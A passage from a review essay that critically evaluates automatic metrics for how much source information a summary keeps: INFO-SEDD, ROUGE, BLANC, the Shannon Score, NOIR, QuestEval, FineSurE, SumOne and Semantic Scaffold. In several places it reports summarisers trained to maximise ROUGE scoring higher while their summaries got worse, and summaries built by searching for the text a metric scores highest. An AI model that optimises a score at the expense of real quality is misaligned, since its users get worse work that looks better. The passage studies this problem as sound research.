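| SMILE | 0.0 | 5.8 | 20.6 |
| KL-DIME | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

Both versions of INFO-SEDD rise at every step, and Foresti and colleagues conclude that they follow the expected trend best. That seems generous. INFO-SEDD-C starts near zero but climbs more than three times as steeply between 0.7 and 1 as between 0 and 0.3. INFO-SEDD-J is closer to a straight line, but it gives 107 nats when there is no information to measure.

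INFO-SEDD-C's values at ρ = 1 are also too high. Foresti and colleagues estimate the entropy of summaries of this length at 256 to 303 nats, and mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the summary. The entropy figures are rough, but INFO-SEDD-C's estimate is about double the higher one. The rival estimators' values are too low, with none above 40 nats. Other estimators did even worse, and one produced estimates in the hundreds of millions.

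Foresti and colleagues didn't test ROUGE, but we can predict how it would behave. The average ROUGE score at ρ is ρ times the average for matched pairs plus (1 − ρ) times the average for random pairs, so it would follow a straight line apart from sampling error. The line would start above zero because any two English texts share words like "the". A good estimator must produce a straight line, but producing one is only weak evidence that an estimator is good. The test also replaces the whole article, so it doesn't show whether an estimator would detect one missing fact or a reversed verdict.

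They also compared INFO-SEDD with the *SummEval* ratings for 15 systems. The appendix makes clear that the "reference texts" mentioned in the main text are the source articles, not human summaries, so the comparison is relevant to preserved source information. INFO-SEDD-C's rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.51 with consistency but only 0.20 with relevance. In *COSMIC*, mutual information and ROUGE-1 both exceeded 0.5 on each quality, although the set-ups differed.

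Foresti and colleagues expected the link with consistency because they thought this rating reflects how much information the text and summary share. But a summary consisting of one true sentence is fully consistent, however little of the text it preserves. Copying is a more likely explanation, as it was for ROUGE, because copied sentences are also easy to predict from the article.

### Training summarisers to maximise ROUGE

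A tougher test is to train a summariser to raise its ROUGE score and see whether its summaries improve. Ordinary training teaches a system to predict the reference summary one word at a time. With reinforcement learning, the system writes a whole summary, receives its ROUGE score as a reward, and is adjusted to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Any mismatch between ROUGE and quality then matters more, because training can raise the score without improving the summaries.

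In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained systems to score well on ROUGE using CNN/DailyMail articles. Five people rated each summary of 100 articles without knowing which system had written it. The system trained on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but its summaries were the least readable. A system trained on both ROUGE and ordinary word prediction, which kept its sentences readable, got the best ratings for readability and relevance. It also had a higher ROUGE score than the system trained on word prediction alone.

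However, a summary's readability doesn't show how much information it preserves. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) provide more relevant evidence in *Answers Unite!*, because they also measured how well summaries answered questions. Training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE above the best published results of the time but lowered the question-answering scores. A summariser's ROUGE score can therefore rise while its summaries become less useful for answering questions, which correlations among existing systems could not have established.

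Reinforcement learning also rewards summaries one at a time, and ROUGE agrees least with people when it scores individual summaries. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) instead used a reward model trained on human ratings. The model's scores matched human judgements significantly better than ROUGE did, and summarisers trained on them received higher ratings than the leading systems of the day.

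Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected a large set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a model to predict which summary people would prefer. People preferred summaries from systems trained to maximise this model's score to those from systems trained to maximise ROUGE. They even preferred them to the human-written references, which would have been hard to achieve by training a system only to resemble those references. But the comparisons were about overall quality, so they don't show which summaries kept more of the source.

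## Scoring a summary by how well it predicts or resembles the source

Someone who has read a good summary should find it easier to guess what the source says. Eduard Hovy and Chin-Yew Lin based a test called the Shannon Game on this idea in 1998, six years before Lin released ROUGE. Three people try to reconstruct a document letter by letter. One can look at the document, one has only a summary, and one has nothing. If the person with the summary needs far fewer guesses than the person with nothing, the summary must have conveyed a lot of the document. Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, report that the numbers of guesses differed by an order of magnitude, as expected, but that reconstructing a document with no help sometimes took over three hours.

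Language models can make the guesses instead. This method needs no reference summary, and a summary can score well without repeating the source's words if it makes them easier to predict.

### Filling in the blanks

Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020), in *Fill in the BLANC*, gave the task to BERT, which learned language by restoring hidden words. Their measure, BLANC, works through the source one sentence at a time:

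1. Hide every sixth word of the sentence, skipping words of fewer than four letters because they are easy to guess.
2. Put the summary in front of the sentence and have BERT fill the gaps.
3. Replace the summary with a row of full stops of the same length and have BERT try again.
4. Shift the gaps along by one word and repeat, until BERT has guessed every eligible word.

If BERT restores N_help words with the summary and N_base with the full stops, out of N_total hidden words, then

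BLANC = (N_help − N_base) / N_total.

Suppose the article about the bridge has 200 eligible words. BERT restores 80 with the full stops and 104 with the summary, so BLANC is (104 − 80)/200, or 0.12. The gain of 24 is a net figure, so the summary might have helped with 34 words and misled BERT on 10 that it would otherwise have got right. Scores can run from −1 to 1 but usually fall between 0 and 0.3. BERT can guess many words from the rest of the sentence, so a score of 0.12 doesn't mean that 12% of the information survived.

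Ten annotators rated the overall quality of 555 computer-written summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. BLANC and ROUGE-L each agreed with the annotators' average rating about as well as the less consistent annotators agreed with the others. The sum of the two scores correlated better with the ratings than either score alone, so they seem to measure partly different things. But on a larger set that included human-written summaries, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the summary's words and the source's did slightly better than BLANC (0.28 to 0.22), and it doesn't require a language model.

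Ratings of overall quality are also a poor test of how much content a summary preserves. In *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020), Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and colleagues had ten annotators rate separate qualities of 300 news summaries. They repeatedly split the annotators into groups of three and seven, then checked whether BLANC or the group of three agreed better with the group of seven. BLANC tended to agree better on fluency and overall quality, but worse on informativeness, defined here as containing all of the article's most important information. The gap was wider on informativeness than on any other quality. It narrowed when BLANC hid every second word instead of every sixth.

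BLANC also missed many factual errors. When the researchers swapped names in 1,500 Daily Mail reference summaries, the score fell in 56% of cases and rose in 32%. A summary with two names swapped still contains both, and BERT can use them to fill gaps in the source.

### From right answers to probabilities

BLANC gives no credit if a summary raises the probability of the right word from 1% to 40% but BERT still prefers another. Egan and colleagues used the probabilities themselves. Their model was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that predicts each word from the words before it. Let L₀ be the negative log-probability of the source with no help, L_S the same quantity when the summary comes first, and L_T when the source itself comes first. They define:

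- Information Difference = L₀ − L_S
- Shannon Score = (L₀ − L_S) / (L₀ − L_T)

These correspond to the three players of the Shannon Game. If GPT-2 needs 300 nats to predict the source unaided, 240 with the summary and 100 with the source itself, the summary saves 60 nats and the source saves 200. The Shannon Score is then 60/200, or 0.30. L_T, here 100 nats, isn't zero because GPT-2 can't predict which source sentence comes next until it has processed that sentence's first word or two.

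One of their examples is a CNN report about Varvara, a gray whale that made a record-breaking migration. The report's information content, as estimated with GPT-2, is 580 units with no summary, 482 after a good one-sentence summary and 52 after the report itself, which gives the summary a Shannon Score of 0.19. Part of the reduction came from words that the summary didn't contain, such as "Pacific" and "journey", so the score rewards implied content in a way that ROUGE can't. But Egan and colleagues also tried a nonsensical sentence that says nothing true about the story, in which a humpback tells mammals that Baja is a website. It lowered the total to 540, a reduction about two-fifths as large as the good summary's.

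For each of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, the reference summary scored higher than the same words in random order and higher than another article's reference summary, but none of the references scored above 0.4.

The table shows system-level correlations (Kendall's τ) with the expert ratings in *SummEval*, as Egan and colleagues report them. chrF counts runs of characters that a summary shares with the references. Density, described earlier, measures copying from the source.

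| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Difference | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Shannon Score | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| BLANC | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Density | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The two new metrics had the highest correlations with relevance of any tested, but only narrowly. With 17 systems, the Shannon Score's lead over chrF, another overlap count, amounts to the ordering of a single pair of systems. Switching from counting correct guesses to using probabilities wasn't the main reason for the improvement over BLANC. When Egan and colleagues kept GPT-2 but went back to counting correct guesses, the correlation with relevance was still 0.56.

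On the DUC data, ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the assessors' coverage scores in both 2001 and 2002, compared with 0.29 and 0.57 for the Shannon Score. But the assessors' scores measured coverage of the reference, not the document, so neither benchmark tested what the Shannon Score is meant to measure. All of these results are dated, since they concern language models from 2018 and 2019 and summarisers from the same period.

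### What the model already knows

The Information Difference would average out to Shannon's mutual information if GPT-2's probabilities were the true ones. Since they aren't, the average over a collection is

average gain = I(T;S) + K₀ − K_S,

where K₀ is the KL divergence between the true distribution of sources and the model's, and K_S is the average divergence once both take the summary into account. A summary can therefore gain simply by correcting the model's expectations. Suppose every article in a collection is about the town council, and a summariser always writes "This is a report on the town council". The mutual information is zero, as for any summariser that never varies its output. But the sentence does make "councillor" and "vote" more probable to GPT-2, so the average gain is likely to be positive.

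The opposite happens with text that the model has already learned. In the earlier example, the source took 300 nats to encode unaided, 240 with the summary and 100 with the source itself. For a model trained on the article, those figures might be 120, 110 and 100. The same summary now reduces the total by 10 nats instead of 60, as though it had lost most of its content, yet its Shannon Score rises from 0.30 to 10/20, or 0.50. If the model had memorised the article perfectly, neither the summary nor the source could reduce the total, and the score would be 0/0. A summary of a famous event could therefore omit the main fact without penalty, because the model could already predict it.

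It is reasonable for a score to give little weight to content that is already known, because information is always relative to what someone knows. Peyrard's theory does the same with content the reader has already seen. But a language model's knowledge is a bad stand-in for a reader's. CNN/DailyMail has been online for years, so current models have probably read many of its articles, while most people who want a summary haven't.

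Egan and colleagues repeated their test with seven language models, and most gave similar results. Larger versions of GPT-2 predicted the articles better, but they improved by about the same amount with and without the summary, and their scores agreed no more closely with the experts' ratings. The exception was the original GPT, which was trained only on books. Its Shannon Score had a correlation of 0.19 with relevance, compared with 0.60 for the smallest GPT-2.

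GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so the researchers had it predict each sentence of the source separately. Summaries therefore scored higher for supplying names that a reader of the article would already know from the previous sentence. When the researchers also gave GPT-2 the previous sentence, the Information Difference's correlation with relevance fell from 0.66 to 0.54.

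### Length and copying

Across the 1,700 *SummEval* summaries, the Information Difference correlated with length at 0.54 and with density at 0.46, while the experts' relevance ratings correlated with each at about 0.2. BLANC correlated even more strongly with summary length relative to source length, at 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.31 for the annotators' ratings.

A link between score and length isn't necessarily a fault in a measure of preserved information. Vasilyev and colleagues suggest dividing BLANC by the ratio of the lengths if length shouldn't count. Copying is a more serious problem, because a language model can very easily predict a phrase it has just read, so a copied sentence scores higher than a paraphrase with the same content. BLANC has an optional rule that skips any source sentence the summary copies exactly, but its inventors left the rule off in their comparisons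 with human ratings, and the rule doesn't skip a sentence if the summary changes one word of it.

Copying can also make a metric look better than it is. In the table above, density alone predicts consistency slightly better than the Shannon Score does. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found the same problem in FactCC and DAE, two models trained to judge whether a source supports its summary. DAE's scores for individual summaries correlated at 0.38 with human judgements of faithfulness but at 0.76 with density. DAE ranked 80% of pairs of summarisers correctly, and density ranked 81% correctly. Among summarisers that were faithful but copied little, both were right only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

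Durmus and colleagues then trained a new metric to judge faithfulness, penalising it for internal representations that could be used to predict density. Its accuracy was 85% over all pairs and 59% among the faithful summarisers that copied little. This suggests that the dependence on copying can be at least partly removed, although 59% is not much better than chance. Nobody seems to have tried the same method on BLANC or the Shannon Score, which measure retention rather than faithfulness.

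### Trivial detail

BLANC counts every hidden word equally, and the Shannon Score counts every nat equally. In the earlier council example, a summary that gives only the first speaker's name should therefore outscore one that gives only the verdict.

In a real article, however, the verdict would affect much more than one sentence. If the council approved the bridge, the article probably also includes quotes from pleased supporters, a construction date and a paragraph about the contractor. A summary that gives the verdict makes all of these easier to predict, while the first speaker's name may help with only one line. Prediction therefore gives some extra weight to central facts, as word frequencies do when ten reporters cover the same event. It will still undervalue a fact that matters a lot to the reader but has little bearing on the rest of the article, such as a side effect mentioned once,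 in the last paragraph of a report on a new drug.

Cachola and colleagues tested BLANC in their study of readers with different professions. BLANC's score, unlike ROUGE's, never fell as they added unrelated sentences to a summary. This is correct for a measure of retained information, but of little use to anyone who wants a concise summary. BLANC's agreement with readers' choices was 0.02 (Krippendorff's alpha), practically chance. Cachola and colleagues conclude that a metric would have to weight information by its importance to the particular reader and allow for what that reader already knows. Neither can be worked out from the source and the summary alone.

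### Comparing embeddings

It is also possible to skip prediction and measure whether the summary and the source have similar embeddings. Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, combines similarity with length in a score called NOIR. If the source has T₀ tokens, the summary has T_N, and D is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, then

NOIR = ln(T_N / T₀) / ln D.

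Foland motivates the score by imagining a summariser that works in steps, each of which multiplies the length by k and the similarity by d. After N steps the length ratio is k^N and the similarity is d^N. The ratio of their logarithms is ln k / ln d for any N, so a summariser should get the same score for short summaries as for long ones. Each step should shrink similarity by a roughly constant factor because random steps in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. This makes the cosine fall almost exponentially over the range that matters.

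Foland had a language model summarise 456 varied paragraphs, then summarise the summaries, then summarise those. The average NOIR was 4.55, which means each halving of the length multiplied the similarity by about 0.86. The predicted similarity at an eighth of the original length is therefore 0.63, close to what Foland observed. Summaries paired with the wrong paragraphs averaged a similarity of 0.35.

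The formula therefore describes this summariser's average behaviour quite well, but it is less convincing as a score for single summaries. A 50-token summary of a 400-token source has a NOIR of 9.3 if its similarity to the source is 0.8, and 19.7 if it is 0.9, so a modest change in the embedding doubles the score. Very short summaries can also get unreasonably high scores. If the single word "bridge" had a similarity of 0.4 to the same source, it would score 6.5, while a 50-token summary with a similarity of 0.7 would score 5.8.

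The human evidence for NOIR is very limited. One person ranked 15 summaries, and the rank correlation with NOIR's scores was 0.36. With so few items, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, though Foland takes it as confirmation. Scores computed with two different embedding models had a correlation of only 0.55. The default model accepts at most 512 tokens, or about 400 words, so it would leave out roughly the second half of a typical CNN/DailyMail article.

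Kompaneets (2026), in *A Geometric Profile of Semantic Information in Text*, argues that no single number can represent the information in a text, and proposes three, all computed from sentence embeddings after merging near-duplicates:

- Novelty is how far the text's average embedding lies from that of a set of neutral sentences.
- Breadth is how many distinct directions the sentences spread out in, multiplied by how far they spread.
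- Integration is the average similarity between each sentence and its second-nearest neighbour.

Subtracting the summary's values from the source's should show what kind of information the summary lost. On made-up examples, these differences helped separate faithful summaries from lossy and off-topic ones. But on 100 pairs of articles and summaries from *SummEval*, the changes in novelty and breadth had correlations of 0.03 and −0.03 with relevance. The correlation for the change in integration was 0.20, the largest of twelve such correlations and on the edge of statistical significance. The other nine were within 0.06 of zero.

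A much simpler quantity, the cosine between the average embeddings of the source and the summary, did better. It measures whether the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it had a correlation of 0.52 with relevance and 0.37 with consistency. Kompaneets accepts that direction should be the main signal when the goal is to match human judgement. But direction, like ROUGE, probably reflects topic more than anything else, so the result isn't evidence that the cosine measures how much of the source survived. The quantities designed to measure that had almost no relation to the ratings.

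### When the metric is itself a summariser

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, object more generally that any metric needing only the source and the summary could in principle be used to produce summaries, by searching for the text it scores highest. No other system could score higher on that metric. Systems that produce similar summaries will score well, and better systems may score lower because their summaries differ.

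Their clearest example is a German sentence saying that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover also means "cat", and Prism-src, a metric based on a translation model's probabilities, gave a much better score to a version in which he has "only one powerful cat" than to the correct human translation.

Deutsch and colleagues tested QuestEval, a summary metric that checks whether questions about the source can be answered from the summary, and vice versa. They built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever source sentence raised the QuestEval score most. These summaries got the highest QuestEval scores on both SummEval and REALSumm, but on REALSumm they were among the worst by ROUGE-2. Nearly all the computer-written summaries also got higher QuestEval scores than the human references. When the researchers used the summaries they had built as references for another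 metric, the resulting system scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with QuestEval's, so QuestEval was in effect comparing each system's output with the summaries it scores highest.

It is less clear how much this counts against measures of retained information. Deutsch and colleagues judged the optimised summaries by ROUGE because new human ratings were too expensive, and a low ROUGE-2 score doesn't prove that a summary lost content. CNN/DailyMail references are short and omit much of the article, so a good measure of retention might score them below longer computer-written summaries. Deutsch and colleagues also acknowledge an earlier study of Prism-src, which found no sign that a system's similarity to the metric's own output distorted its ranking. They didn't test BLANC or the Shannon Score, although the same argument applies to both. The text that most helps GPT-2 predict an article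 might be a list of its rarest names and phrases rather than a readable summary.

They advise using such metrics to diagnose what a system is doing, not as a target for systems to maximise. This seems right for public rankings, but there is now some evidence that a prediction-based target can work for training.

### Compressing an AI agent's history

AI agents that search the web or write software build up long records of what they have read and done. Rereading the whole record at every step takes a lot of computation, and eventually the record no longer fits in the model's input, so developers have a model replace the older part with a summary. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write these summaries, using a metric related to BLANC as the reward.

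They divide the old history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hide half of them. A second language model, which training doesn't change, tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the visible ones and the summary. A third model compares each reconstruction with the original and scores recall, the share of the original content recovered, and precision, the share of the reconstruction that the original supports. The reward is

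R = average of (recall + precision) − λ · (summary length / maximum length),

with λ set to 0.1. If recall is 0.6, precision is 0.8 and the summary uses half its allowance, the reward is 1.35. This avoids two of BLANC's weaknesses: a reconstruction in different words can still get credit, and extra length has a price.

The table shows how well an agent performed with the full history and with summaries by three versions of the same 2-billion-parameter model. The benchmarks cover web research (DeepSearchQA), software repair (SWE-bench Verified), and answering questions about past conversations (LongMemEval-S).

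| What the agent reads | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Summary, trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Summary, trained on a judge's ratings | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Summary, no extra training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Training on reconstruction made the summaries more useful on all three tests, and more so than training on another model's opinion of the summary. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, training on ROUGE lowered question-answering scores. The summaries also cut the cost of the first task by more than three-quarters and of the second by almost exactly three-quarters. They also helped models unrelated to the one that did the reconstructing. On SWE-bench Verified, agents based on four other models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all did better with SumOne's summaries than with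 their own.

Success at a task is still an imperfect measure of what a summary kept. On DeepSearchQA, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.38 with the full history and 0.46 with the summaries. The summaries can't have contained more information about the history than the history did, so they must have made it easier to use, perhaps by removing clutter. An agent can also finish a repair without most of the details in its record. On LongMemEval-S, which tests for such details directly, Zhang and colleagues found a much larger loss, from 0.77 to 0.47, with summaries 89% shorter than the conversations they replaced.

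## Counting which facts and questions from the source survive

Instead of testing whether a summary helps a model predict the source, we can write down what the source says and check which items the summary conveys. This takes three steps:

1. Before looking at any summary, a person or a language model lists the facts in the source, or writes questions that the source answers.
2. They mark how important each item is, or keep only the most important ones.
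3. A person or model goes through the list and decides whether the summary conveys each fact or answers each question.

The simplest score is coverage, the share of items that the summary conveys. If the council article yields ten facts and a summary reports two of them, the approval and the cost, its coverage is 0.2, whatever words it uses.

The Pyramid method and RoSE also check summaries against a list of statements, but they take the statements from reference summaries, so any omissions or errors in those summaries carry over to the list. A list drawn from the source avoids this problem, but an article can yield dozens of facts, most of which a good summary should omit. Someone therefore has to decide which facts count, which the writer of a reference summary has already done.

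### QuestEval and FineSurE

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, had a model write questions whose answers were the names and nouns in the source. A second model then looked for the answers in the summary. The recall part of their score is

recall = Σ W(q)·A(q) / Σ W(q),

where A(q) is the second model's probability that the summary contains an answer to question q, and W(q) is the question's weight. Suppose the questions about the verdict, the cost and the first speaker have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. A summary that clearly answers the first and last has a recall of 1.0/1.6, or 0.63.

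The weights come from a classifier that learned which questions the CNN/DailyMail references tend to answer. On *SummEval*, the share of questions that were important by this standard and answered in the summary correlated at 0.38 with the experts' relevance ratings, compared with −0.06 for unimportant questions that the summary answered. Preserving minor content evidently did little for relevance, as we would expect if the experts were rating how well the summary selected content. But the learned weights raised the full metric's correlation only from 0.375 to 0.392.

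QuestEval's recall also gives credit for wrong answers. A summary that wrongly says "The council rejected the bridge" still answers the question of what the council decided. A separate precision score is supposed to catch such errors. Because the weights come from reference summaries, the editors' choices still determine what counts as important. *LongSumEval* (2026) uses newer language models to write the questions and simply reports the share that the summary can answer.

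In *FineSurE*, Song, Su and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to check what share of a list of short statements, called key facts, a summary conveys. This share is the completeness score. They define completeness as including all the key facts of the input text, but people write the list or, if nobody has, a model extracts it from the reference summary. For the REALSumm dataset, people also wrote the list from the reference summaries. Completeness scores there had a correlation of 0.69 with human scores, compared with 0.48 for ROUGE-1, but FineSurE had an advantage because the human scores were based on the same list. With a list that GPT-4 extracted, the correlation was 0.57.

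A completeness score can be misleading when the key facts don't come from the source. In *SAUCE*, Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) ran FineSurE on summaries of accurate transcripts, using key facts extracted from those same summaries. Completeness was 100% in all four languages they tested. They call this unrealistic, since any summary of a long conversation leaves something out, but we should expect it because a summary contains the facts extracted from it.

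### Choosing the facts that count

SAUCE takes its facts from the source, a telephone conversation. A ten-minute call often yields more than 100 facts, so Sung and colleagues have GPT-4o list only the 20 most important. The model's choices vary, so they run it five times and pool the lists. A fact in all five lists counts five times as much as a fact in only one. This resembles the Pyramid method's weighting, although five runs of one model are likely to agree more than five people would. A smaller model, DeBERTa, then checks each fact against each line of the summary.

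In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote 200-word summaries from either accurate English transcripts or the error-filled output of speech-recognition and translation software. The errors reduced the summaries' coverage of the original conversation by nearly half, but the conversation still supported more than 90% of the facts in the summaries. GPT-4o had written more generic summaries when the text was garbled. Checking only faithfulness would have missed most of the lost coverage.

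Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, sort facts into three levels (themes, supporting ideas and details) instead of keeping only the top ones. GPT-4o divided 16 recent novels into passages and listed 22,333 facts across these levels. Six language models then read whole novels and wrote summaries in answer to questions about particular passages. The table gives the range of recall across the six models.

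| Level | Questions about meaning | Questions about plot |
|---|---|---|
| Themes | 76–90% | 77–95% |
| Supporting ideas | 43–54% | 43–64% |
| Details | 11–27% | 15–38% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with details. That may be true, but a good summary drops details first, and the recall figures don't show whether a model missed a detail or was right to leave it out.

A fact's importance can also be judged by how often it appears. *FactSim* (2026) holds that a good summary of product reviews should contain the facts the reviews mention most often. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) has models write shorter and shorter summaries and tracks which questions remain answerable. The questions still answerable from the shortest summaries indicate what the model treats as important, which may differ from what a reader needs.

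*UniSumEval* (2024) has several models propose key facts, then has people confirm that each is significant, correct and relevant. Human judgements of importance are not very stable either. According to *Rating Roulette* (2025), the *SummEval* experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.80 on consistency but only 0.40 on relevance. Any score that uses importance labels is affected by that disagreement, even if a model applies the labels the same way every time.

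### Planting the facts in advance

Researchers who create the source themselves know which facts it contains. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) had language models write ten collections of about 100 documents each, half of them news articles and half conversations. They planted about 60 facts in each collection, with every fact appearing in at least five documents. The summariser had to write a bullet-point answer to a question on one subject, citing the documents it used.

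Each planted fact on that subject earns 100 points if the summary conveys it fully, 50 if partly, and 0 if not. In one example, the source contains three pieces of advice from students about exam stress. The summary fully conveys the first, a routine of studying for 25 minutes and resting for 5. It names the meditation app in the second but omits that the student uses it for 15 minutes every morning, and it leaves out the third, a breathing exercise. Coverage is the average of the three scores, (100 + 50 + 0)/3, or 50.

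Nine models that read the whole collections had average coverage of 45 to 76. Two people, who spent two hours on each summary and read only the relevant documents, averaged 74.5 over ten summaries. Given the relevant documents, Claude 3 Opus scored 81.4, though the people cited their sources better. These models are far out of date, so we can infer little from the scores about what current ones retain.

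When researchers plant facts in a source, they know exactly what it contains, but the summariser can choose what to include more easily. Laban and colleagues told the summarisers how many points to make, and every planted fact on the subject counted equally. The facts were also independent, whereas in a real article a verdict is connected to its reasons and consequences. The test therefore measures how well a model finds and reports scattered facts more than how well it judges their importance.

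*Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023) examined summaries of real news, where several articles about the same event often contain different information. Summaries by four language models were mostly faithful but covered too little of this varied information. Laban and colleagues report that the study's best automatic measure of coverage had a correlation of just 0.37 with human judgement. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) used the same collection and still relied mainly on a language model to judge coverage, because having people read every set of articles for every comparison would have cost too much.

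### Judges that give everyone nearly full marks

Having a language model rate each summary's completeness on a scale is simpler than using a list, but the ratings can bunch together near the top. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) found this in *Preserving What Matters* while choosing models to write summaries at ServiceNow, a workplace software company. On 445 contracts, the average ratings of eight models differed by at most 0.002 for avoiding hallucination, 0.06 for faithfulness and 0.18 for completeness, on a scale that ends at 1. On public collections of scientific papers, government reports and patents, the overall ratings of five models fell between 9.0 and 9.6 out of 10.

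Similar ratings don't prove that the judge is failing. If eight models all write faithful summaries, they should all get high marks for faithfulness. But choosing among them requires finer distinctions, and one way to get these is to have the judge rank summaries instead of rating them. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, model judges ranked six summaries of each text and agreed with the human majority on 72% to 84% of pairs.

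### Semantic Scaffold

Fahimi and colleagues chose to go back to lists. In their method, Semantic Scaffold, GPT-4.1 reads the source and writes:

- 20 to 100 short facts
- 20 to 100 questions, each with a brief answer
- the important people, organisations, products and concepts, with the attributes of each

It labels each fact and question as a main point, a supporting detail or "other". The last label is for boilerplate, metadata and dates, and it takes an item out of the fact and question scores, which seems risky for contracts. GPT-4.1 then checks every summary of that source against the same lists. This gives three scores:

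- Fact Preservation Score: FPS = (M_s / M_c) × (1 − S_s / S_c)
- Question Preservation Score: QPS = (Q_s / Q_c) × (1 − R_s / R_c)
- Entity Preservation Score: EPS = attributes preserved / attributes listed

M_c and S_c are the numbers of main and supporting facts on the list, and M_s and S_s are the numbers of those facts that the summary conveys. Q and R are the corresponding counts for main and supporting questions.

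Suppose a source has 10 main facts and 40 supporting ones.

| Facts kept | Share of all 50 facts | FPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8 main, 0 supporting | 0.16 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 |
| 8 main, 12 supporting | 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| 10 main, 40 supporting | 1.00 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

The summary that preserves everything gets the lowest possible score by design, because Fahimi and colleagues want a summary to keep the main points and compress the rest. They advise against relying on FPS alone for documents such as clinical trial protocols and audits, where readers need the details. FPS and QPS therefore measure selection, despite the word "preservation" in their names. The share of facts conveyed, which the paper also reports, comes closer to measuring how much of the source survives.

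The scores also depend heavily on the labels. The summary with 8 main and 12 supporting facts has an FPS of 0.56. If GPT-4.1 had labelled four of those supporting facts as main points, the same summary would have 12 of 14 main facts and 8 of 36 supporting ones, and its FPS would be 0.67.

One of the paper's examples shows how debatable the labels "main" and "supporting" can be. The source is a page of Windows camera settings with four main facts and three supporting ones. A summary by GPT-4o conveys three main and two supporting facts, for an FPS of 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.25. A summary by one of ServiceNow's in-house models conveys only two main facts and one supporting fact, but scores higher, at 0.33. One of the supporting facts is that some desktop apps may still use the camera when the settings on the page are off. Someone worried about privacy would probably consider that the most important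 fact on the page.

### Does a wider spread help?

On the contracts, the new scores separated the models more than the judge's ratings did. EPS ranged over 0.32, compared with 0.18 for completeness.

| Model | Completeness (judge) | Share of all facts | FPS | QPS | EPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
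| GPT-4.1 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The judge's completeness ratings rank the models in the same order as FPS and QPS, apart from one tie, and EPS swaps only one pair. Fahimi and colleagues argue that a team relying on the judge would pay for a larger model than it needs, because GPT-4.1-mini leads on QPS and EPS. But GPT-4.1-mini also leads on the judge's completeness rating. Much of the spread in scores comes from GPT-4o. Without it, the range falls to 0.08 for completeness, 0.11 for FPS and 0.18 for EPS.

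A wide range of scores doesn't make the metric valid, because random numbers would also separate the models. To show that the differences matter, we would need to know which summaries people prefer or find more useful, and the study didn't compare its scores with human preferences. Fahimi and colleagues describe that comparison as the natural next step.

The paper's limited human evidence casts some doubt on the method. Human-written summaries of 235 screenshots of software problems conveyed 53% of the facts, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash's and more than those of five other models. Yet their QPS was the lowest, at 0.60, and only GPT-4o had a lower FPS. The paper describes the human summaries as a target rather than a ceiling. If they are a target, it is odd that they have the lowest QPS.

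Using GPT-4.1 both to write the list and to check the summaries is another weakness. If it omits a clause or misrates its importance in the list, the check can't correct the mistake, and models that make similar choices may benefit. The contract results show no simple sign of favouritism, since GPT-4.1 came third on FPS and GPT-4o last. Still, the researchers work for a company that sells AI products and included its models in some of their tests, so replication by others would be valuable.

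### Disagreement with ROUGE

Fahimi and colleagues also compared ROUGE-L with the judge's average rating on two public collections, one of financial texts such as earnings calls and one of government reports and bills. Five models summarised either single documents or groups of related documents, with group summaries limited to 100 words. In all four cases, the model with the highest ROUGE-L score was different from the one the judge rated highest.

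| Texts | Setting | Best by ROUGE-L | Best by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
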